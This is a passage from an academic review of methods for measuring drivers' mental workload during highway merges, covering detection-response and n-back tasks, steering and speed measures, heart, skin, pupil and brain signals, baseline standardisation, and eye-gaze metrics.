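NHTSA, the US road safety agency, tested several versions of the task and found that two minutes of data gave the best sensitivity. Two minutes contain about 30 signals, so a researcher would need 15 eight-second merges of the same kind to collect as many. Siebinga and colleagues' merges lasted about twice as long, and their ten repetitions of each kind would have yielded about 40 signals, but many of those would have come before the conflict began or after the drivers had settled it.

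Pooling data from many drivers could let researchers plot when the group's responses slow down during a merge, which they couldn't do for any one driver. If 24 drivers each go through ten eight-second merges, researchers get about 480 signals, or 60 for each second of the merge. Triggering a signal at the same point in every merge would provide more data about that point, but it would break the standard's rule on random intervals, and drivers might learn to expect the signal.

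Some evidence suggests that the task can follow such quick changes. Boehm and colleagues had people refuel a fleet of simulated drones while responding to a buzzer about every four seconds. Their responses to the buzzer depended partly on what had happened in the fleet a few seconds earlier. This time resolution is the main reason to use the task in a merge. The task is not clearly more sensitive than a questionnaire. Boehm and colleagues cite a comparison in simulated and real driving in which the NASA-TLX was slightly more sensitive to differences in load.

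### The n-back task as a known load

The n-back task adds mental load in graded steps, while the detection response task measures how much capacity the driver has left. In the version Stojmenova and Sodnik describe, the driver hears a series of digits. After each one, the driver says aloud that same digit in the 0-back task, the previous digit in the 1-back task, or the digit before that in the 2-back task. A driver who hears 3, 9, 7, 4 in the 2-back task says "3" on hearing the 7 and "9" on hearing the 4.

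In *Assessment of Drivers' Mental Workload by Multimodal Measures*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 24 men drive a simulator for an hour on each of three days, once with no added task, once with a 1-back task and once with a 2-back task. In the two added tasks, the men pressed a button when a digit matched an earlier one. Their average NASA-TLX score was 32 with no added task, 42 with the 1-back task and 52 with the 2-back task. Measures of speed, pedal use and lane position also changed with the difficulty of the task.

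Researchers can use the difficulty levels of the n-back task to calibrate other measures. Suppose a 1-back task on an empty road slows a driver's responses to the detection task by 60 milliseconds, and a tight merge without the n-back task slows them by the same amount. The merge then seems to take up about as much capacity as the 1-back task. ISO (2019) included the n-back task when it revised its specification for calibration tasks.

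Each level of the n-back task sets a fixed demand, but drivers' workload can still differ, and ratings in Huang and colleagues' study varied widely at every level. The task also mainly loads memory for spoken digits, while merging requires drivers to watch traffic and predict its movement. A measure could therefore respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other.

### Driving measures and why they are ambiguous

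Researchers can also look for signs of workload in the driving itself, without adding a task. *Measuring driver behavior* (De Waard and Rothengatter, 1998) describes weaving and control of headway as measures of how well a person performs the main task of driving. The table lists these and other common measures.

| Measure | What researchers calculate | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in lane position | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position in the lane | Wind, curves or the lane change itself |
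| Steering reversals | How often per minute the driver changes steering direction by more than a set angle | Lane width and speed |
| Steering entropy | How hard it is to predict the next steering movement from the last few | A sudden swerve to avoid something |
| Speed | Average speed, or how much it varies | Caution, or a decision to yield |
| Headway | Distance to the car in front divided by speed (25 m at 90 km/h is one second) | Braking by the car in front |

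To calculate steering entropy, a computer predicts each position of the steering wheel from the three before it and records the error. Abrupt corrections produce larger errors than smooth steering. The computer sorts the errors into nine bins, whose widths depend on the driver's normal steering. If *p*ᵢ is the proportion of errors in bin *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₉ *p*ᵢ. It is 0 if all the errors fall in one bin and 1 if they are spread evenly over all nine.

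Drivers can hide a change in demand by changing speed. In *What determines drivers' speed?*, Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018) had 24 people drive a simulated car 1.8 metres wide in lanes between 2 and 3.6 metres wide. In two runs the speed was fixed, at 90 or 130 km/h. In another, the drivers chose their speed, and they drove faster in wider lanes.

Melman and colleagues studied what drivers keep constant when they choose a speed. Such a quantity should change with lane width when speed is fixed but stay about the same when drivers choose their own speed. Skin conductance, often used as a sign of experienced risk, did not meet the first criterion. Effort ratings and the time left before the car would cross a lane marking did not meet the second. Steering reversals came closest to meeting both. Drivers who can slow down may therefore make about as many steering reversals on a demanding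 road as on an easy one, so researchers should report speed alongside any steering measure.

Speed is an especially ambiguous sign of workload in a merge. A driver on the ramp may slow down because they need time to think, because the gap looks dangerous, or because they want to let the other car go first. Lane position is also hard to interpret, because changing lanes requires moving sideways. In Siebinga and colleagues' simulator, participants had only pedals, so there was no steering to measure.

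### When mental load makes lane keeping steadier

Variation in lane position does not reliably rise with workload. Paxion and colleagues cite studies in which it increased when drivers answered a phone or moved from a straight road to city traffic, but also one in which motorway entrances and exits made no difference. In other experiments, extra load made drivers hold their lane more steadily. Cooper, Medeiros-Ward and Strayer found this effect even after accounting for where drivers looked (*The Impact of Eye Movements and Cognitive Workload on Lateral Position Variability*, 2013).

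*Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) offers the main explanation, the cognitive control hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, mental load impairs only the parts of driving that need deliberate control, such as dealing with something new or unpredictable. Well-practised parts, which run automatically, stay the same or sometimes improve. For example, an experienced driver keeps in lane automatically on a calm day but usually needs deliberate control to work out whether another driver will yield. The paper's review found that results across the literature mostly fit the hypothesis.

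Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, had tested a similar idea by adding gusts of wind in a simulator. A mental task worsened lane keeping in the gusts, when drivers had to pay attention to steering, but improved it without wind. *Lane keeping under cognitive load* seems to contradict this. Its participants also drove in a crosswind, with instructions to hold a steady position, yet a memory task reduced their weaving and made their steering follow the wind more closely. The paper attributes this to drivers protecting their lane keeping at the expense of other parts of driving.

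The cognitive control hypothesis is consistent with both results if steering against the wind was automatic in one experiment but not in the other. This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand which parts of driving are automatic.

Arousal may also explain why a memory task can steady lane keeping. In *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, Markkula and Engström (2017) noted that drowsiness and mental load have opposite effects on lane keeping, and asked whether they are two ends of one scale. If a memory task steadies the car by waking the driver up, steadier driving is a sign of arousal and a poor measure of how much capacity the task took.

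The hypothesis also affects what researchers can conclude from the detection response task. In a later paper, Engström, Markkula and colleagues reported that they knew of no study with realistic stimuli in which mental load delayed braking when something unexpectedly loomed ahead. Pressing a button at an arbitrary signal needs deliberate control, while braking for a looming car may be automatic. So a merge that slows a driver's button presses by 100 milliseconds does not necessarily slow emergency braking.

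The disagreement continues. *Cognitive load in cyclists while navigating in traffic*, from December 2025, states that load can improve lane keeping but describes delayed braking under high load as a consistent finding. The two claims about braking are compatible if the delays occur in situations that drivers expect or have to interpret, such as a brake light coming on ahead.

### The outcome of a merge belongs to two drivers

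Researchers can easily record which car went first, how large the gap was and whether the cars collided, but none of these measures one driver's workload. Suppose two cars start level and reach the merge point 1.5 seconds apart. The driver in front may have sped up to arrive 1.5 seconds earlier, the driver behind may have slowed down to arrive 1.5 seconds later, or each may have contributed half of the gap. The gap is the same in all three cases, but the drivers may have done very different amounts of thinking.

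Using how often a driver goes first as a measure of performance has a similar problem. When two people drive against each other, exactly one of them goes first in every merge without a crash, so the total cannot show that a condition was harder for both. Collisions are also too rare to be useful. There were 28 in Siebinga and colleagues' experiment, an average of between two and three for each of the eleven starting conditions.

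If the other car is an AV, its software affects which car goes first. A driver may go first more often simply because the AV yields. The driver may find this easy or may spend several anxious seconds wondering whether the AV will yield. Each driver's pedal inputs are more informative because they show when that person acted and how often they switched between braking and accelerating, but these inputs are also partly responses to the other car.

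### Whether the added task changes the negotiation

A second task could change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. Stojmenova and Sodnik compared driving with and without the detection response task on a quiet simulated motorway, where participants tried to hold a constant speed. Average speed barely changed, but acceleration varied more with all three types of signal, and speed varied more with lights and vibrations. Pupil size did not change significantly, which they took to mean that the task added no mental load. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that drivers had to put more effort into holding their speed. Biondi cites an experiment that did find an added load. Castro and colleagues conclude that the task does affect driving, but usually too little to matter.

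Small changes in speed may matter more in a merge than on an empty motorway, because the other driver uses them to guess who will yield. A car that speeds up and then eases off may look hesitant. The second task might also lead that car's driver to brake early and merge behind, which would lower the workload that researchers want to measure. Under the cognitive control hypothesis, extra load should impair this kind of negotiation.

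The n-back task is the bigger risk, since the driver has to keep digits in mind throughout the merge. Researchers can avoid this by using it only in separate calibration drives. The detection response task has to run during the merge, but participants can do half of their merges without it. If the task changes how often they yield or when they first touch the brake, its scores apply to a different negotiation from the one that takes place without its signals.

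Researchers should also avoid combining the detection task with other button presses. ISO warns that frequent manual inputs, about one or more per second, can slow responses because the hands are busy. In Scarì and colleagues' experiment, for example, pressing the safety buttons could have slowed responses to a detection task.

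## Heart, skin, pupil and brain signals

A detection task gives the driver something extra to do during a merge. Body sensors record continuously without adding a task, but they don't measure workload alone. Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* that every bodily signal they know of responds to several mental states.

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, while its parasympathetic branch is more active at rest. Mental work usually raises sympathetic activity and lowers parasympathetic activity, but so do fear and physical exertion.

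### Heart rate and heart rate variability

Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity. Software finds the sharp peak that marks each beat and measures the interval to the next one. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60 divided by the interval in seconds, so an interval of 0.75 seconds gives 80 beats per minute.

Memory tasks usually raise heart rate, both in simulators and on real roads. More difficult traffic has a less consistent effect, and Nilsson and colleagues cite two simulator studies in which it had none. Heart rate also rises for other reasons. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses*, from 2026, describes sharp increases when drivers enter a tunnel and the view changes abruptly.

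The heart can also slow at a demanding moment. It slows briefly when something new catches a person's attention, and when a golfer concentrates before a putt. In one simulator study that Nilsson and colleagues cite, heart rate typically fell as people approached traffic situations designed to make them uneasy. A driver's heart may therefore slow while they are working harder, such as when they watch a gap close.

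Heart rate variability, the variation in the intervals between beats, comes partly from breathing, since the heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Variability tends to fall during mental work, as parasympathetic activity falls. The most common measure in these studies is the RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. If four successive intervals last 800, 830, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 30, −40 and 20, their squares average about 967, and the RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 31 milliseconds.

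Another measure, the pNN50, is the percentage of successive heartbeat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. Researchers can also split the variation into slow and fast rhythms. Many have used the rhythm at about 0.1 cycles per second as a sign of mental effort, but each cycle takes about ten seconds, so a 16-second merge contains fewer than two.

Recording errors can distort RMSSD much more than pNN50. For example, a recording might have 100 intervals of about 700 milliseconds and an RMSSD of 30 milliseconds. If the software misses one beat, it records an interval of about 1,400 milliseconds, which differs from the intervals before and after it by about 700 milliseconds. The RMSSD rises to about 103 milliseconds, while the pNN50 changes by at most 2 percentage points.

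### Skin conductance

Two electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance (how easily a weak current passes through the skin) in microsiemens. Sweat increases conductance. Researchers separate the slowly changing skin conductance level from skin conductance responses, which are short rises that they count or add up.

Only the sympathetic branch controls sweating, so skin conductance is a cleaner sign of arousal than heart rate. That doesn't make it a cleaner sign of workload, because the sweat glands on the palms react mainly to emotion, and a response can also follow a surprise, a deep breath or a movement. Even at rest, people have one to three responses a minute for no obvious reason. Nilsson and colleagues add that starting a task often changes skin conductance more than making the task harder does. The signal may therefore show that a driver has become more alert without showing how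 much work the merge took.

### Pupil diameter and the light in a headset

An eye tracker measures pupil diameter in millimetres. Pupils widen with mental effort and emotional arousal, and they narrow in bright light or when the eyes focus on something near. As a task gets harder, they typically widen in steps and then level off, or shrink again once the person can no longer keep up. A smaller pupil could therefore mean a merge was easier or that it overwhelmed the driver.

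Effort has a small effect on pupil size compared with light, which can change a pupil's diameter by several millimetres. In *Quantifying Drivers’ Physiological Responses to Take-Over Requests in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, Gruden, Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues found that drivers' pupils widened by an average of 0.17 millimetres, from 3.78 millimetres, in the five seconds after a takeover request.

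Keeping the room lighting constant doesn't solve this, because the light that reaches the eye also depends on where the driver looks. Gruden and colleagues assumed that their simulator screens were uniformly bright. In Nilsson and colleagues' simulator, pupil diameter differed between a windy stretch through an open field and two other traffic scenes. The wind had no measurable effect on the pupils, so a difference in brightness between field and forest is a plausible explanation.

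A virtual-reality headset blocks outside light, so nearly all the light reaching the eyes comes from its displays. Pupil size can still change when a driver glances from dark asphalt to a pale sky, or when a white car fills half the view. In a merge, drivers look at the other car just when they have to decide what to do, so light and workload change together. If drivers look longer at an AV than at a human-driven car, the car's colour alone might explain a difference in pupil size.

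The experimenter controls everything the headset displays, so they can give the sky and road similar brightness and keep the other car the same colour in every condition. They can also log the brightness of the image around the point where the driver is looking, and measure each driver's pupil response to plain grey screens before the first merge. Replaying a merge to the driver who drove it would expose them to roughly the same light without requiring them to make decisions, although they might look elsewhere the second time.

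### Electrical brain activity and blood oxygen

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the outer layer of the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Software then calculates the signal's strength in different frequency bands. According to *MultiMental-IAS* (2026), a paper that introduces a dataset on drivers' mental states, under mental load alpha activity (8–13 cycles per second) often falls, while theta activity (4–8 cycles per second) at the front of the head rises.

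The evidence from driving is less consistent. Nilsson and colleagues cite driving studies in which mental tasks raised both alpha and theta, but their own n-back task changed neither. Theta also rises with fatigue and briefly after a surprise, and alpha rises when the mind wanders.

EEG can in principle follow changes within a second or two, but eye movements and tense muscles also produce electrical signals that the electrodes pick up. Nilsson and colleagues used an algorithm to split each recording into roughly 28 components, and discarded about 12 because they appeared to contain too little brain activity or too much eye activity. Merging adds to the interference because drivers turn their heads. If they wear a headset, its straps may also press on the electrodes.

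Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen in the cortex. A headband shines near-infrared light into the forehead and detects how much comes back. Haemoglobin absorbs this light differently when it carries oxygen, so researchers can calculate changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated blood. Active brain areas receive more oxygenated blood.

*A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026) recommends fNIRS for driving because it is portable and relatively robust. *Simulation for All* (2025), a guide to building simulators for several road users, includes an fNIRS headband for assessing workload when people interact with AVs. But the increase in blood flow takes several seconds to peak, and changes in blood pressure or in the blood supply to the scalp can produce a similar signal. The headband also takes up the same space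 on the forehead as a virtual-reality headset.

### Calibration with graded tasks

In a calibration experiment, researchers impose known levels of load and check whether they can rank them correctly from the signals. Huang and colleagues did this with many signals at once in their three one-hour drives. The signals tracked the difficulty of the n-back task much less closely than the drivers' workload ratings did.

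| Measure | No added task | 1-back | 2-back | Usual expectation as load rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 79.5 | 89.1 | 89.2 | Rises |
| RMSSD (milliseconds) | 40.1 | 54.6 | 76.6 | Falls |
| pNN50 (%) | 49 | 32 | 33 | Falls |
| Skin conductance level (microsiemens) | 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | Rises |
| Pupil diameter (millimetres) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.61 | Rises |
| Theta power (μV²/Hz) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Rises |
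| Alpha power (μV²/Hz) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Falls |

The differences in pupil diameter, theta and alpha were not statistically significant. Heart rate and pNN50 differed between driving with and without a memory task, but not between the easier and harder memory tasks. Skin conductance was highest at the middle level, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it is insensitive to high load.

They suggest that the pupils didn't respond because the added task used sound. This is doubtful, because Nilsson and colleagues also used a spoken n-back task and found that pupils widened at each level. Averaging over a whole hour may also explain the result, since drivers could have got used to the task.

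The increase in RMSSD, which Huang and colleagues treat as their most sensitive heart measure, is the strangest result. It rose while the pNN50 fell, although both reflect rapid variation between beats. Missed or falsely detected beats could explain this. The standard deviation of the intervals between beats was also between 283 and 419 milliseconds, while Mehler, Reimer and Wang found values of 45 to 50 in their on-road study, *A Comparison of Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Indices*. Longer recordings give larger values, but probably not six to nine times larger. Huang and colleagues filtered their recordings, but some errors seem to have remained.

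Mehler and colleagues found results closer to what theory predicts. They analysed heart data from 25 young adults on a highway, in two-minute periods. Average heart rate was 75.4 beats per minute when driving with no added task, 78.4 with a 0-back task and 84.0 with a 2-back task. The RMSSD fell from 33.0 to 29.7 and then 23.2 milliseconds, while skin conductance rose from 13.7 to 15.0 and then 15.3. Heart rate distinguished the periods best. However, the tasks always came in order of difficulty and drivers earned money for doing well, so growing nervousness could have added to the effect.

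Nilsson and colleagues balanced the order of the tasks in a simulator study with 63 men. Heart rate, RMSSD, skin conductance and pupil diameter all changed in steps from plain driving to the 1-back and 2-back tasks. But as the drivers repeated the tasks, the effect on heart rate shrank, while the effects on RMSSD and pupil diameter did not. If the drivers had learned the task or stopped trying, all three effects should have faded. Some of the early effect on heart rate may have come from initial stress that wore off.

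Mehler and Reimer, in *How Demanding Is “Just Driving”?*, used graded tasks to estimate the load of driving itself. Twelve people drove on a highway, sometimes while doing a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task, then repeated the tasks in a parked car. Heart rate and skin conductance increased with each level of difficulty. Highway driving without a task produced about as much arousal as the 2-back task in the parked car, so Mehler and Reimer infer that driving may take more work than people realise.

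This comparison equates levels of arousal, not workload. Driving involves movement and some real danger, which a memory task in a car park does not. The parked tasks also always came last, when people had practised them and had probably relaxed. Plain driving could therefore involve much less workload than a 2-back task, even though the heart rates matched.

Reviews support using these signals, within limits. *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 studies of conditionally automated driving and found that doing a non-driving task raised heart rate and skin conductance and lowered heart rate variability. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) recommends combining heart measures with questionnaires in workplaces, partly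 because heart sensors are cheap and not very intrusive.

The results are hard to apply to merges because the studies manipulated such different things. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, a 2026 review, found no shared working definition of cognitive load. The studies it covered used measures and tasks such as n-back tasks, Tetris, flight manoeuvres, ratings and error rates. *Driving-Context Classification from Wearable Physiological and Motion Signals During Real-World Driving*, also from 2026, reports that driving research rarely separates the effect of workload from that of the road.

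### How quickly the signals respond

In most of the calibration experiments, the load stayed constant for a minute or more. Takeover requests are better for measuring how quickly signals respond, because researchers know exactly when the demand changes. Gruden and colleagues had 30 people ride in a simulated AV that issued three takeover requests in about 20 minutes. They recorded when each signal first moved more than one standard deviation from its average over the previous minute, and when it settled again. The table gives both times, measured from the request.

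| Signal | Average time to first change | Range | Average time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 2.2 s | 0.2–13.3 s | 9.4 s |
| Skin conductance responses | 7.7 s | 1.0–22.8 s | 21.8 s |
| Skin temperature | 7.9 s | 0.6–30.6 s | 25.3 s |
| Heart rate | 16.2 s | 2.7–28.1 s | 51.6 s |

The order is plausible, but the exact times are less reliable. Skin temperature changed by an average of only a few thousandths of a degree, yet the method gave it a response time of about eight seconds. Any signal that fluctuates will eventually cross the threshold, so some of the other "responses" were probably due to chance too. Gruden and colleagues also averaged heart rate over ten seconds, which makes its timing less precise, and had not yet corrected the recordings for movement.

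Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, measured how long heart signals took to settle after a planned takeover. They analysed data from 38 people who did a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task in a simulated AV, then took over with ten seconds' warning and drove for a minute. They fitted straight lines to longer and longer stretches of the signal after the takeover, and took the end of the best-fitting stretch as the settling time. Heart rate settled after 20 seconds on average and the RMSSD after 23. Across the six combinations of road and task, the times ranged from 15 to 36 seconds for heart rate and from 17 to 29 for the RMSSD.

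Melnicuk and colleagues summarise this as 20 to 30 seconds. They also found that heart rate during the ten-second warning did not differ by preceding task, and concluded that heart measures are unlikely to be useful for such short transitions.

The settling time may partly reflect drivers still adjusting to manual driving, since their average lane position took up to 22 seconds to settle in the same experiment. The heart itself can respond within seconds of an event, with a single beat coming early or late, but researchers need many beats to distinguish a small change from ordinary variation. The first change may also go in the opposite direction from the later one. In Gruden and colleagues' study, heart rate fell by about 2% within five seconds of the request and was slightly above its starting level after 30 seconds.

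Nilsson and colleagues compared two moments as drivers approached a merge. The drivers were heading towards an intersection at about 80 km/h while another car came from the right. Skin conductance rose and pupils widened consistently between 500 and 80 metres before the intersection, a stretch that takes about 19 seconds to drive. Changes in heart rate were small and inconsistent.

Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological Measures of Risk Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, distinguished slow changes in risk from sudden ones. Twenty people rested in a simulator and then rode in an AV through suburbs and a rainy city centre, for two minutes each. Finally, the AV swerved away from a truck and hit a garden fence. RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, fell between rest and the suburbs, while skin conductance responses didn't change. Skin conductance responses rose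 sharply during the truck event, then returned to their earlier level. They therefore recommend heart rate variability for measuring responses to slow changes in risk and skin conductance for sudden ones.

The contrast between RMSSD and skin conductance depends partly on how the researchers divided the recording. They calculated RMSSD over two minutes, so the 30-second truck incident shared a window with the recovery, but they used 30-second windows for skin conductance. RMSSD also didn't differ between the suburbs and the city centre. It may have reflected the change from sitting in a dark, silent simulator to watching traffic. The skin conductance result is more convincing, but the passengers had nothing to control during the incident, so it probably reflected mostly fright.

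### Fitting the signals to a merge

Suppose a driver notices a conflict five seconds into a 16-second merge. Based on Gruden and colleagues' average delays, the pupil would respond at about 7 seconds, skin conductance at about 13 and heart rate at about 21, after the merge has ended. At 80 beats per minute, the heart would beat only about 21 times during the merge.

Pupil diameter is therefore the best of these signals for tracking workload during a merge, if researchers can account for the effect of light on the pupil. They can align many merges at the moment the other car becomes visible and average the pupil traces. EEG is also fast enough, but drivers' movements make it hard to use.

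Researchers need to keep recording skin conductance after the merge, because a window that ends too early misses the response. A longer window, however, can also include the driver's relief at getting through or annoyance at having to yield. The window should be the same length in every condition. Otherwise, a condition with longer encounters will collect more spontaneous responses even if the driver does no more work per second. At a rate of one to three spontaneous responses a minute, a 16-second merge would contain between 0.3 and 0.8 of them on average.

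These signals also take time to recover after a merge. If the next merge starts after 20 seconds, some drivers' skin conductance will still be raised from the last one, and heart rate may take almost a minute to settle. Leaving a minute between merges would help, but few experiments could then include 110 merges per driver, as Siebinga and colleagues did. Heart rate and its variability are easier to use over a block of several similar merges. A block average can't show which part of a merge was difficult, and it includes the waits between merges, which therefore need to be equally long in all conditions.

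### Baselines and scores standardised within each driver

People differ greatly in resting heart rate, sweating and pupil size, so researchers often subtract a baseline, the driver's own value when the event of interest is absent. Mehler and colleagues used two minutes of plain driving as the baseline, and Nilsson and colleagues used the minute before each task for skin conductance.

Rest is not always a neutral baseline. In the study by Perello-March and colleagues, participants tended to have a higher heart rate at rest than during and after the truck incident, perhaps because the experiment was new to them. For a merge, a better baseline would be a quiet stretch of driving before the other car appears, as long as the driver has recovered from the previous merge.

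Researchers can also standardise within each driver by subtracting the driver's average over all conditions and, often, dividing by the driver's standard deviation. This makes it easier to see how a driver's scores vary between conditions, but it removes differences in average level between drivers. The invented example below shows heart rates, in beats per minute, for two drivers who meet only AVs and two who meet only human drivers.

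| Driver | Meets | Baseline | Wide gap | Tight gap | Average of both merges | Scores after subtracting that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV | 70 | 78 | 86 | 82 | −4, +4 |
| 2 | AV | 76 | 84 | 92 | 88 | −4, +4 |
| 3 | Human | 66 | 68 | 76 | 72 | −4, +4 |
| 4 | Human | 72 | 74 | 82 | 78 | −4, +4 |

Before standardising, the AV group averages 85 beats per minute and the human group 75. Afterwards, both average zero. The effect of the tight gap is still 8 beats per minute, but the difference between the groups is gone, and no statistical test can recover it from the standardised data. Dividing by each driver's standard deviation would also remove differences in the size of the effect. With only two merges per driver, someone whose heart rate rose by 16 would get the same scores as someone whose heart rate rose by 4.

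Relative to baseline, the AV group's heart rate rises by an average of 12 and the human group's by 6. Of the original difference of 10 between the groups, 4 existed before the merges and 6 arose during them.

Researchers sometimes want to remove differences between groups. Nilsson and colleagues measured pupils with different eye trackers in two groups, and the trackers gave different absolute values. After the researchers subtracted each person's median, the groups no longer differed significantly.

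Perello-March and colleagues tested whether traffic raised arousal by having half of their participants ride through traffic and half through empty streets. They standardised each person's scores to an average of 50, which largely removes any difference in overall level between the groups. They found no such difference, but this is therefore weak evidence that traffic had no effect. They also tested whether the groups changed differently from rest to driving, which standardising still allows, and found no difference. With ten people per group, only a large effect was likely to show up.

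The problem doesn't arise if every driver meets both AVs and human drivers, and the researchers standardise each driver's scores across all the merges. If they standardise the AV merges and the human merges separately, each set averages zero, so the averages can't show a difference between them.

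## Where and how long drivers look

An eye tracker records where drivers look as well as their pupil size. A merging driver has to keep track of the other car, the road ahead and the end of the ramp, but can look directly at only one of them at a time. In one merging experiment, Scarì and colleagues used the time drivers spent looking at the other car as their measure of workload. Whether that is reasonable depends on how gaze changes when people have more to see and when they have more to think about.

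### Gaze measures and how eye trackers obtain them

As people look around, their eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next. The table shows the most common gaze measures for an invented driver during an eight-second merge.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation duration | Total fixation time divided by the number of fixations | 6.4 s / 20 = 320 ms |
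| Fixation frequency | Number of fixations divided by the length of the merge | 20 / 8 s = 2.5 per second |
| Looking time | Total time the gaze is on a given object, in seconds or as a share of the merge | 2.4 s on the other car, or 30% |
| Gaze spread | Standard deviation of the gaze angle | 9° horizontally, 6° vertically |
| Blink rate | Number of blinks per minute | 2 blinks in 8 s = 15 per minute |

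Researchers also measure gaze spread with percent road centre, the share of gaze points that fall within an area around the road ahead. Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, used a rectangle 20 degrees wide and 15 degrees high, centred on the direction in which the driver looked most often. Other studies have used circles, or areas only 8 degrees wide, so the percentages are not comparable across these studies.

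Most eye trackers film the eyes with infrared cameras, and software calculates the gaze direction from the images. The driver first looks at a set of known points to calibrate the software. Cameras mounted in the car can show that the driver looked to the right, but not at what. Eye-tracking glasses also film the scene, and a person or a program then has to label the object in each look. This step is easier with a virtual-reality headset because the simulator stores the position of every object. Software can extend a line from the eye into the virtual scene and log the first object it hits. If the tracker takes 60 readings per second and the line hits another car in 90 of them, the driver looked at that car for 1.5 seconds.

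Small or distant objects are a problem for all of these systems. Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, used a tracker with a typical error of 0.5 to 1 degree. A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 2 degrees of the view at 50 metres and 1 degree at 100 metres, and less in most mirrors. An error of 1 degree can therefore cause a look at the car to be recorded as a look at the road beside it.

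Studies also define fixations differently. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, counted only fixations of at least 150 milliseconds. Bakhchina and colleagues counted those of at least 100 milliseconds and let the gaze move by up to 1 degree between readings (60 degrees per second). Under this rule, smoothly following a passing car with the eyes counts as one long fixation, which a stricter rule might split into several or leave out. Fixation durations are therefore best compared within a study.

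### More to see and more to think about

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether workload makes fixations longer or shorter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Perceptual Load and Cognitive Load by Fixation-Related Information of Eye Movements*, suspected that these studies had varied two different things, perceptual load (how much there is to take in) and cognitive load (how much there is to work out).

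Liu and colleagues tested this on nine students with a modified version of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around the screen to change the rules. To raise perceptual load, they added objects and words without changing the solution. To raise cognitive load, they changed or moved a key word so that the solution took more steps and was less obvious. Each student played five puzzles in each of the four combinations of perceptual and cognitive load, with up to five minutes per puzzle. An eye tracker below the screen took 500 readings per second, and the researchers left out fixations shorter than 80 milliseconds.

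The students solved 91% of the puzzles with low cognitive load and 38% of those with high cognitive load, and their average NASA-TLX scores were 35 and 55 respectively. Perceptual load had no significant effect on their performance, but both kinds of load affected their fixations. The last column of the table is the product of the two averages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Condition | Fixation duration | Fixations per second | Fixation time per second |
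|---|---|---|---|
| Low perceptual load | 330.3 ms | 2.48 | 0.82 s |
| High perceptual load | 312.3 ms | 2.61 | 0.82 s |
| Low cognitive load | 313.6 ms | 2.62 | 0.82 s |
| High cognitive load | 329.0 ms | 2.47 | 0.81 s |

The students made shorter and more frequent fixations when there was more to see, and longer and less frequent ones when there was more to think about. Liu and colleagues explain this with load theory. They argue that a crowded screen limits how much people can process in each fixation, so they need more fixations, and that hard thinking leaves people less able to ignore irrelevant items, so they process more in each one. A simpler possibility is that people's eyes tend to stay where they are while they think. Students also failed most of the puzzles with high cognitive load, so some of the longer fixations may come from being stuck.

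Total fixation time hardly changed. The eyes are nearly always fixating on something except when they jump or blink, so longer fixations leave time for fewer of them. The changes in duration and frequency are therefore nearly the same result. Multiplying average duration by average frequency probably overestimates total fixation time slightly, because people who make longer fixations usually make fewer of them, but the overestimate is probably similar in each condition.

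These results don't show that people look more in total when workload rises. They also don't show how long people look at any one object, because Liu and colleagues analysed fixations on the whole screen. If a driver makes 20 fixations during a merge, either two or fifteen of them could be on the other car.

Bakhchina and colleagues found the same pattern in fixation duration in a much larger simulator study, in which 685 people drove on an empty highway and in a city with traffic, with and without an n-back task. Fixations were shorter in the city than on the highway, and the n-back task lengthened them on both roads. Blink rate also fell in the city and rose with the n-back task.

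This makes either measure hard to use in a merge, because a difficult merge gives the driver both more to see and more to think about, and the two effects could cancel out. The effect of thinking was also inconsistent across people. In the city, the n-back task changed fixation duration in the expected direction for only 65% of drivers, when chance alone would give about 50%. Gaze measures were also only weakly related to NASA-TLX ratings, with no reported correlation stronger than 0.2.

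### Mental load keeps the eyes on the road ahead

Drivers who are thinking about something unrelated to driving usually look more at the road ahead and less at everything else. In *Effects of verbal and spatial-imagery tasks on eye fixations while driving* (2000), Recarte and Nunes had twelve people drive 84 km on real roads while doing verbal tasks and tasks that involved picturing things. Drivers looked at a smaller area during the tasks, especially the imagery tasks, which also lengthened fixations and reduced looks at the mirrors and speedometer. Judging by the drivers' pupils, all the tasks took similar effort, so how far gaze narrows may depend on the kind of thinking as well as the amount.

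In *Mental workload while driving* (2003), Recarte and Nunes also tested what drivers miss. Twelve people drove in real traffic while doing mental tasks and responding to visual signals. The mental tasks made them worse at detecting the signals, mainly because they noticed the signals late and identified them poorly.

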